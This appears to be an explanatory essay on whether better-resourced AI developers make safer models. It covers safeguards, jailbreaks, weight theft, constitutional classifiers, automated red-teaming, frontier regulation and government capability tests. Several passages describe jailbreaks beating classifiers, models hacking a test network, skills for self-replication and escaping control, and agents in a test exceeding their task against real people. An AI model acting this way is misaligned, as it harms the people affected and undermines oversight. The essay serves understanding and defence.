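# Whether the Largest AI Developers Make Safer Models Because They Have More Resources

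## What the claim says and what it could mean

The few companies that build the most capable AI models can spend more than anyone else on studying how those models go wrong, preventing misuse and guarding against theft. Some people infer that these companies' models are safer than those of smaller developers. Critics answer that the most capable models pose dangers that weaker ones don't, so the companies building them need separate rules however much they spend. Others think safety depends less on a company's size than on competition and the choices the company makes under it.

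The dispute is partly about facts and partly about what the words mean. "Large" can describe a model or a company. "Safer" can describe how well a model resists misuse, how carefully a company behaves, or how much danger the public faces. Two people who use these words differently can give opposite answers and both be right.

### Models, weights and safeguards

General-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task. Each is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple connected units. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection, and training adjusts these weights until the model does well. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) describe the usual stages in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In pre-training, developers run the model through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, which takes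 weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Then, in post-training, they reward the answers they want and penalise the ones they don't, which takes less computing power and more human labour. The resources to build a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. A hundred thousand H100s, each running at a third of that speed for 90 days, would perform roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Some laws use training compute to determine which models they cover.

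A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Training compute is only a rough guide to capability. It has become less reliable because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from better post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

Once training ends, the weights are a set of files. Anyone with the files and enough chips can run the model and train it further. Some developers keep the files private and give customers access to the model over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

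Safeguards are measures to stop users from getting harmful help. Some are built into the model's weights through post-training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests. Others operate outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous questions or answers, a second model that monitors conversations, and staff who close the accounts of people who keep trying. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Sometimes rephrasing the request or splitting it into smaller, harmless-looking steps is enough. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests, so an attacker who finds one does not need a new jailbreak for each request.

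Developers stack safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. This helps, but an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) summarises tests in which sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time.

### Safety and security

In this debate, safety means keeping a model from causing serious harm. The harm may come from a person misusing the model or from the model itself, for instance through misalignment, where it pursues aims or takes actions its developer did not intend. Security means protecting the developer's weights, secrets and systems from theft and tampering. A company can do well at one and badly at the other. For example, a model that refuses every dangerous request is safe in ordinary use, but it is insecure if its weights are stored on a poorly guarded server.

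A thief who copies a model's weights doesn't get the filters, monitoring or account checks, which run on the developer's own machines. Of the safeguards, only the trained refusals are in the weights, and further training can weaken or remove those. The stolen copy is then much like an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that nobody can recall open-weight models after release, that users can remove their safeguards more easily, and that they can run where no one is monitoring.

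Theft is worse than publication, though, because a company that plans to publish weights can first check whether the model is safe enough without safeguards outside the model. If the weights are stolen, the company may have judged the model acceptable only because those safeguards were in place. Much of a closed model's safety therefore depends on its developer's security.

Security also bears on misalignment. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of one of the company's own models, examines, among other dangers, whether a model might copy itself out of the company's control and continue operating on its own. The controls that keep thieves from stealing weights also make this harder.

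### A large model and a large company

Large companies often release small models. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models of different sizes and capabilities. A small model from OpenAI may benefit from the company's safety staff and monitoring while posing little of the danger that people fear from frontier models. A finding about large companies therefore may not hold for large models, and a rule for large models may exclude much of what large companies sell.

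Developers with much less revenue can be only months behind the leaders in some capabilities. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Leading AI companies*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Yet in October 2026, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on Epoch's index of hacking-related capabilities.

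Developers with modest means can reach such levels in one way through distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself push the frontier forward, but it lets a developer avoid part of the expense of getting close.

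Nobody outside the companies can rank the models by size with much confidence. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points to limited data on the training compute of closed frontier models since early 2025. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, urges companies to publish the figure for each model, since they know it and could release it immediately. Until they do, a developer's size is easier to estimate than a model's, though estimating it still takes a lot of guesswork.

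### Who the largest developers are

The largest developers are the few companies with the most money and computing power for building general-purpose AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of them: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs (the AI division of Facebook's parent company) and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Epoch estimates how much computing capacity each company used at the end of 2025, counting both owned and rented chips.

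Because the companies use different chips, Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts their chips into H100-equivalents. It divides the number of low-precision operations a chip can perform by the number an H100 can perform, then multiplies by the number of chips. For example, one of Google's seventh-generation chips counts as about 2.3 H100s.

| Developer | Median estimate, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
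|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Electrical capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips, and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's electrical capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips, and a guess at the division's share |
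| SpaceXAI | 635,000 | 587,000–787,000 | Company statements about its data centres |

The figure in the SpaceXAI row comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The launch announcement gave 615,000, but the difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in some of the other rows.

The OpenAI figure is among the best supported. The company disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, which Epoch AI converted into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales mix. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud computing spending gave a similar result, 1.64 million chips. For Anthropic, Epoch relied mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI is a rival and not a neutral source, and its claim is hard to reconcile with reports that Anthropic spent only about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips or growth late in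 the year might explain the difference.

Google and Meta both own enormous numbers of chips, but it is unclear what share goes to developing their AI models. Google rents many of its chips to customers, and Meta uses a large part of its own to choose the posts and advertisements people see. Epoch estimates DeepMind's share of Google's working chips at 32% to 67%, and the Meta division's share of Meta's at 33% to 81%.

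The intervals overlap so much that the order of the five is uncertain. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that OpenAI was well ahead of Anthropic, and probable that SpaceXAI came fifth. OpenAI and DeepMind are about equally likely to have led. This uncertainty makes it hard to show that safety rises with resources among the five.

The order may also have changed since. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than its reported cloud bill for all of 2025. OpenAI's compute spending was growing about threefold a year. SpaceX had begun renting one of its main data centres to Anthropic, so a competitor now uses some of the capacity in the bottom row of the table.

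These numbers measure a company's resources for research, training and answering users. At OpenAI in 2025, the split between research and development and serving users was roughly even. None of the figures shows how much a company devotes to safety. They also don't rank the companies' products. Epoch AI describes the five as probably the richest in compute, "though not necessarily the leaders in model quality", and estimates that together they used less than half of the world's AI compute.

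### Three meanings of "safer"

In the narrowest sense, a model is safer if it has better safeguards than an equally capable rival. A tester could try the same jailbreaks on two models that are equally good at biology and count how often they work on each. If the models weren't equally capable, the weaker one might look harmless simply because it has no dangerous information to give.

"Safer" can also describe a company's conduct. A careful company tests for dangerous capabilities before release, holds a model back when the tests go badly, and tells outsiders what it found. Outsiders can see much of this in documents. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, their policies on which dangerous capabilities to test for and what to do if they find them. Outside groups rate companies on these practices. Good conduct ought to lead to good protection, but a company can follow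 its procedures faithfully and still release a model whose safeguards are easy to break.

"Safer" could mean lower total risk, which is the meaning that matters most to the public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The total risk from a company's models depends on how well the safeguards work, but also on what the models can do, how much they do without supervision and how many people use them.

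A model with better safeguards can still pose a greater total risk if it receives more dangerous requests. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, and the large company's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests while the small company's stop 95%. If the large company receives 10,000 such requests and the small one receives 1,000, then 100 get through at the large company and 50 at the small one.

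That doesn't settle which company the public should prefer. If the large company closed and its users moved to the small one, 500 of their dangerous requests would succeed instead of 100. Researchers call the relevant quantity marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A claim about total risk therefore needs to state whether it compares the model with no model at all, with its predecessor, or with whatever people would use instead.

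Greater capability can have the same effect as greater use. In April 2026 Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had released only to selected customers. Anthropic judged it the best-aligned model it had released so far, and judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic reasoned that harm occurs only if the model attempts something harmful and succeeds. Mythos Preview seemed less inclined to pursue bad aims, and Anthropic's monitoring had improved. But the model was much more capable, worked with less supervision and was better at getting around restrictions.

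*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, quotes Anthropic comparing the model to a mountain guide. A careful, experienced guide can put clients in more danger than a careless beginner, because the experienced guide takes them up harder mountains.

In this case Anthropic was judging its own model, and it compared the model with its own earlier ones instead of equally capable rivals. Its judgement also leaves out deliberate misuse. Even so, this is a case of a developer finding that its model had become both better behaved and more dangerous. The case is also evidence about Anthropic's conduct, though it is hard to say whether that evidence is favourable. Anthropic disclosed that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security while developing the model, and that the same standard of rigour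 would not be enough for more capable models.

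## The case that greater resources make models safer

Anthropic has made the fullest public case that safety work needs a well-resourced company. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says a major reason the company exists is its belief that it is "necessary to do safety research on 'frontier' AI systems". An organisation that does this must put safety first and be able to build large models, which few can afford.

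### Safety research at the frontier

Anthropic gives four reasons why researchers need large models. Some of the worst problems, such as a model that deceives people, may appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers can't study them properly in weaker ones. Some safety methods also work only on capable models. In debate, for example, two models argue opposite sides of a question to help a human judge it, which is pointless if neither can argue well. Researchers also need to see how a method's results change as models grow, because they care most about models that don't exist yet. Finally, if a future model is very dangerous, Anthropic expects only work on large models to produce convincing evidence of the danger. That evidence would be most useful during the adaptation buffer, the time before the same capability becomes cheap and widely available.

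Anthropic thinks paying for access to someone else's model isn't enough for researchers who want to study the model's internal calculations or change its training. Paid access lets them send in questions and get answers back, but this work requires the model itself.

The same essay contains some exceptions. Anthropic's researchers had early success in tracing the internal workings of small language models, and planned to deliberately train traits such as deception into models too weak to do harm. Open-weight models now also let outsiders study the internals of systems that are only months behind the best in some capabilities. The argument is therefore strongest for problems that first appear in the most capable models.

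Anthropic also admits that a safety-minded company that builds frontier models may speed up the technology it worries about. The company trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began releasing Claude later, when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Anthropic hopes that good practice will spread to its rivals. On the page for its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) says that risk rules should be "exportable", meaning that other companies could adopt them. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated safety goals, Anthropic (2026) hopes to inspire other developers to publish their own. The company calls this kind of competition a "race to the top". According to Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations*, it has also given away costly data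 from red-teaming, which is attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. Developers and others have downloaded one of these datasets hundreds of thousands of times.

If this works, the large companies' spending makes everyone's models safer, and the difference between large and small developers shrinks. If small developers' models were found to be just as safe, that might be a result of the large companies' spending, so it would not show that the money was wasted.

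### How money could become protection

Much safety work is a fixed cost, meaning that it stays the same however many people use the product. A company has to test a new model for dangerous capabilities whether a thousand people or a billion will use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thorough safety programme costs $200 million a year. A company with a billion users would spend 20 cents per user each year. A company with a million users would spend $200 per user, about what a $17 monthly subscription brings in over a year. The smaller company would have to charge more, lose money or do less safety work.

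Developers have many safeguards and security controls to pay for. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its safeguards lists real-time filters, later monitoring of conversations, access controls, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, intelligence on attackers and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. The Responsible Scaling Policy page adds 17 groups of security controls that the company planned in October 2024. These include requiring several people to approve access to the weights, planting fake weights as bait for intruders and sweeping offices for listening devices. A small developer would pay less because it has fewer staff and computers to protect, but it would still need most of these measures if its model were equally dangerous.

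Some safety costs grow with use. A filter that reads every answer needs more chips as people ask more questions, so a company with a thousand times as many users pays roughly a thousand times as much to run it. Size gives no direct advantage in running the filter, but a larger company has more reason to fund research that makes it cheaper.

Scarce specialists, such as people who understand both biological weapons and the ways language models fail, also gather in a few firms. The paper on Anthropic's latest filters, *Constitutional Classifiers++* by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), has 29 authors, all at the company, with different people handling the detection methods, the attacks and the monitoring of real traffic. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* also describes repeated testing by specialists from the American and British government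 AI institutes, with daily contact during critical phases. These testers have limited time and will probably give most of it to the developers whose models worry them most. The UK institute has linked the strength of a model's safeguards to the effort its developer puts into them.

Larger developers can also spare more computing power for safety research. A thousand H100 chips would be less than 0.1% of the capacity that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. A small developer that gave a thousand chips to safety research might have none left to train its model.

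Heavily used products also give their developers more data on misuse. Suppose that one conversation in a million contains a new kind of attack. A company that handles 10 million conversations a day will see about ten examples daily, enough to start training a filter within a week or two. A company that handles 10,000 a day will see about one example every 100 days. Similarly, according to Anthropic's roadmap, stopping a coordinated espionage campaign can require investigators to look for patterns across many users. In September 2026 the company published case studies of malicious operations it had found and disrupted over eight months, according to its *Security* page. However, a popular product also attracts more attackers, and dealing with the extra attacks uses up part of this advantage.

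Finally, a company with more to lose has more reason to avoid a disaster. If a safety measure lowers the chance of a ruinous accident by 0.1 percentage points, it is worth $500 million to the owners of a $500 billion company. It is worth only $1 million to the owners of a $1 billion company, who might sensibly refuse to pay more than that.

But owners can't lose more than the company is worth. If the accident would cost the public $1 trillion, the owners of the $500 billion company have a financial reason to count only half of the damage. That is still far more than the thousandth that the small company's owners would count. A disaster could also hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* warns that "a single catastrophic failure could halt progress for decades". That risk gives the leading firms a selfish reason to care about their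 rivals' safety, and perhaps to share what they learn.

### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the best-documented case of a large developer using its resources to build a safeguard. These classifiers are models that estimate whether text is harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the developers build them. They write a "constitution", a set of rules defining which kinds of content are harmful and which are acceptable. They use it to generate large amounts of artificial training text, then vary that text and add many harmless examples. They train one classifier to screen users' inputs and another to screen the main model's outputs as it writes them. When a new danger appears, they can change the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

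Anthropic reported that the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Reports Classifiers Cut Claude Jailbreak Rate from 86% to 4.4%* (2026). Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that they raised computing costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless questions. These figures come from an improved version. An earlier prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attacks but refused too many requests and cost too much to run, according to Anthropic's announcement of *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). When Anthropic offered rewards for breaking the system, participants found one universal jailbreak.

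Cunningham and colleagues then made the system much cheaper to run. They first replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the question and answer together. This catches answers that look innocent on their own, but it raised the running cost by 50%. They then lowered the cost by adding a small classifier that checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

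In the final version, a "linear probe" does the first check. As the main model writes, it produces internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. Because the main model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. For one mid-sized open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier. For those, the system combined the two scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the classifier's at 45%.

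The table gives Cunningham and colleagues' results. A "serious flaw" is an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted as detailed if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards.

| System | Added running cost (earlier design = 100%) | Serious flaws per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
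|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The earlier design added about 23.7% to the cost of running Claude, while the final one adds less than 1%. The final system also refused less traffic, 0.05% compared with 0.38% for the version Anthropic described in 2025. But a rebuilt version of the earlier design refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop came from something other than the new architecture.

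The gain in strength is also less certain than the saving. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious flaw in the final system. At the earlier design's rate, they would have found three or four. But if the new system were no stronger and the attempts were independent, testers would still find one flaw or none about 12% of the time. No tester found a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions. Bounty participants didn't find one for the two-classifier system in the third row either, but experts working outside the bounty did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

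A large company has more reason to pay for this research because the saving grows with its spending. If one company spends $1 billion a year on answering users and another spends $10 million, cutting the added cost from 23.7% to under 1% saves the first about $229 million a year and the second about $2.3 million. The second company might not be able to afford research that would be a bargain for the first. Anthropic also had access to Claude's activations, smaller models of its own to turn into classifiers, and a month of real traffic on which to count refusals, all of which an outside researcher would have lacked. Now that Anthropic has published the design, a smaller developer can copy much of it without paying for the failed attempts.

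### Automated red-teaming

A company also has to find the flaws in its safeguards. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* rewards outsiders who find universal jailbreaks that get past its constitutional classifiers. In February 2026, the company set a goal of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as the bounty's hundreds of participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal on October 6, nearly three months early.

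Anthropic compared its automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026), the comparison covered 24 combinations of eight challenges and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 and equalled it in one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had stayed open for weeks or months.

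In November Anthropic published more detail and said the system is called Anvil. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), reports that testers in one biology bounty spent more than seven weeks and 430 hours but found a serious jailbreak for only one of the eight questions, and weaker ones for three others. Anvil, which Anthropic built on Claude, also got past the hacking safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and model that the company tried, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours for each.

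A company that can afford to run such a system could test every new safeguard within days and have time to fix any flaws before release. The results also mean that classifiers already in use had serious weaknesses that hundreds of motivated people had missed, and a well-funded attacker with a similar system might find them too. The 23 wins are good evidence that Anthropic's spending improved its search for flaws, but finding flaws doesn't fix them. Knowing whether Claude became safer would require testing Anvil against the classifiers after Anthropic has repaired them.

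### Airline profits and accidents

Neither of these cases compares a rich company with a poor one. Aviation allows something closer to that comparison, because airlines' profits are on record and their accidents are hard to hide. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Rose, an economist, asked whether an airline's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating expenses, predicted its accidents the following year. The model treats accidents as rare random events:

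expected accidents = departures × exp(a + b × last year's margin + other factors)

The other factors include the average length of flights, the airline's past experience, its share of international flights and the year. Rose estimated b at about −0.97, so a margin 7.6 percentage points higher went with about 7.4% fewer accidents (0.97 × 0.076 ≈ 0.074). For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.54. But the effect became larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, which makes it unlikely that the link arose only because good managers produced both profits and safety.

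The link was strongest for the smaller airlines. For the six largest, profits had no clear effect on accidents. Rose suggests that large airlines may have more money to draw on, so that a bad year doesn't force them to cut back on safety, or that the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, may watch them more closely. Size itself didn't seem to help much either. Among airlines that were breaking even, the estimated accident rates of small, medium and large carriers were too close to tell apart. The study gives much more support to the idea that a company short of money is more dangerous than to the idea that the richest company is the safest.

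Later research complicates even the first idea. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. They were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. One possible explanation is that managers close to a profit target cut safety spending to reach it.

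The airline analogy also has limits. Rose measured profit, and a large AI developer can have plenty of chips and investors' money without being profitable. Airlines must follow detailed safety rules, and passengers and insurers can punish a careless one, but the victims of a misused AI model may never have been the developer's customers. A profitable airline flies much the same aircraft as its competitors, whereas an AI developer with more money can build a more capable and possibly more dangerous model.

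### What the argument depends on

Resources make models safer only if companies spend them on safety, the spending works and the danger doesn't grow faster than the protection.

The fixed-cost argument shows that a large company can afford safeguards, but not that it will choose to fund them. A company that could protect a billion users for 20 cents each could decide not to spend the $200 million. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), emphasizes developers' choices. He writes that the risk depends on what safeguards developers build, how they test them, how carefully they train a model and how well they can see inside it. Money helps with all of these. He adds that developers must be willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Holding a model back means giving up revenue, and a large company may have to give up more.

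Even well-funded protection can fail for ordinary reasons. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors. The company downgraded the risk verdict it had published in February. Contractors are probably less likely than anonymous users to want a weapon, but the classifiers Anthropic had spent years developing gave no protection in those exchanges.

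The danger may also grow faster than the safeguards improve. If a company halves the share of attacks that succeed while the harm from each successful attack triples, the expected harm rises by half. The danger can also be hard to measure, as it is in biology. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that the company's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Those tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

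## The case that the largest models need rules of their own

Because dangers can grow faster than protections in this way, some researchers want governments to regulate the strongest models separately. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) made an early and detailed case for this. Its 24 authors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and they did not all endorse every claim.

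They defined a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that could seriously threaten public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. They didn't think the models of 2023 had such abilities, but they thought the next generation might.

### Three problems

The first problem is that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. As developers add computing power and data, a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly, but particular skills can improve abruptly. Anderljung and colleagues cite unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. There are too many skills for developers to test them all. Abilities can also grow after release, when customers train the model further or connect it to tools such as search engines. Users of early language models found that just asking for step-by-step reasoning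 produced much better answers. A model that passed its tests at release could therefore become dangerous later.

Misuse of a released model is also hard to prevent. Attackers keep inventing new jailbreaks, and the purpose of a request is often unclear from its text. The same persuasive writing could go into a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign. Unexpected capabilities make prevention harder, since a developer can't design safeguards against an ability it doesn't know about.

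Finally, capabilities spread beyond the developer that creates them. The most advanced models of 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, so many more people could misuse a model than could build one. They might get it because the developer published the weights, someone stole them, or another developer reproduced the result, which commonly took one to two years. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied, and within a week people had posted them on public websites. Nobody can withdraw weights once they are public, even if someone later discovers that the model has a dangerous ability.

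### Standards, visibility and compliance

Anderljung and colleagues propose three building blocks for regulation. The first is a government-supported process in which companies, independent experts and consumer representatives help write safety standards. Under the initial standards they suggest, developers should test for dangerous capabilities and for how reliably they can control the model, let outside experts examine it, and keep watching for new risks after release. The test results should determine how they release it. If a model poses severe risks that its developer can't reduce with enough confidence, the developer should keep it from the public, guard it against theft and consider deleting it.

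Regulators also need to see what developers are doing. Rules could require companies to disclose information about their models and training, submit to audits and report serious accidents. Legal protection for whistleblowers would help when a company withholds information.

Then someone has to make sure that developers follow the standards. The mildest method is voluntary certification, which the paper says would probably not be enough. A regulator could also fine companies or require a licence before they release a frontier model, much as governments license drugs. The paper also discusses licences for development, because thieves can take a model before its release. It says licensing would be excessive for the models of 2023.

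They also list ways regulation could backfire. Licences could concentrate power in the companies that hold them. Regulators who depend on those companies for expertise could start serving their interests, and compliance costs could slow safety research. Some of the authors worked for companies that might have gained from rules their smaller rivals couldn't afford. That is a reason to examine the proposals closely, but it doesn't affect whether the three problems are real.

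### What the strongest models can do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has some of the best evidence on whether new models bring new dangers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on two years of research into more than 30 systems.

In one study, people without scientific training wrote laboratory plans for viral recovery, the production of live virus from genetic material. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan as those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are successes divided by failures, so if 10% of the internet group had written a feasible plan, the figure for the frontier-model group would be about 34%, not 47%.

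A plan still has to be carried out in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resembled making a virus. Only 5.2% of those with access to language models completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone, a difference well within chance. But these percentages represent only about four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the frontier. Together the two studies suggest that models had made planning much easier for novices, while manual skill was still a serious obstacle.

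The evidence on hacking is stronger. AISI found that the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level computer security tasks in late 2023 and half of them two years later. In 2025, it tested the first model that could complete security tasks that normally require a human to have more than ten years' experience.

AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Two models released that spring exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

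The newest results come from a "cyber range", a simulated computer network for testing attacks. AISI spent five months preparing one called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. Earlier ranges contained a weakness for the models to find, but this one had stronger defences and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke in without human help every time they completed a run. An older OpenAI model never succeeded. The table uses figures from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

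| Model | Successful runs | Median time to break in | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had switched off the models' hacking safeguards, so a member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra shouldn't expect the same help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the network also had no security team watching for intruders, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the models would do against a well-defended company with staff on duty. It does show a large difference between OpenAI's older model and its two newer ones on the same network.

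AISI has also measured skills a model would need to copy itself and escape its developer's control, such as obtaining computing power and passing financial services' identity checks. The success rate on 11 simplified tasks rose from under 5% for the best model of early 2023 to over 60% for two models by summer 2025. The models did best at early steps such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on other machines and stay there. As of December 2025, AISI had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously.

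### How the 2023 argument has held up

Events have supported the prediction about spread most clearly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that the best open-weight models matched the hacking performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Both gaps are shorter than the one to two years that Anderljung and colleagues gave in 2023 for reproducing a result, although AISI measured only hacking. The open-weight models' safeguards did little to stop AISI's testers. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers tried again a few times.

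The prediction about misuse has also held up. By December 2025 AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The jailbreak took ten minutes to find for one system and more than seven hours for another released six months later, so developers can make misuse much harder even if they can't rule it out.

The claim about unexpected capabilities is harder to judge. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to last much longer. But Anderljung and colleagues had named hacking as a possible danger in 2023, and AISI had watched models improve at it for years, so the surprise was how soon they could break into a hardened network.

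A jump on such a test can also come from gradual improvement. Suppose an attack has 30 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will complete the attack about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). At 99% per step, it will complete the attack about 74% of the time. If researchers counted only completed attacks, they would see an almost useless model become a dangerous one. If they also measured each step, they would see steady progress and could use it to predict the jump. The risk to the network's owner would still jump, because only successful attacks do harm.

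A model can also cause trouble before its developer releases it. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector. AISI had given the agents internet access to imitate the tools of a real attacker. It then paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened control of internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. The incident supports the proposal to regulate development as well as release, and also shows that evaluators can make mistakes.

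The scheme depends on highly capable models continuing to take a lot of resources to build, an assumption that Anderljung and colleagues state openly. They write that if millions of people could build such models, governments might have to concentrate on how people use them and on defending against attacks. So far, a new frontier model still costs far more than most organisations can pay, but its hacking abilities reach open-weight models within months. Rules for frontier developers can give the public those months to prepare, but can't keep a capability scarce permanently.

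### Failures that reach everyone

A widely used system can do great harm even if it couldn't help anyone build a weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe a system that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies use, and that handles billions of dollars of commerce a day. An attacker might hide instructions on web pages that trick the system into revealing its users' secrets, or slip text into its training data so that it malfunctions when it receives a particular signal. A single flaw of this kind could disrupt organisations throughout the economy at once.

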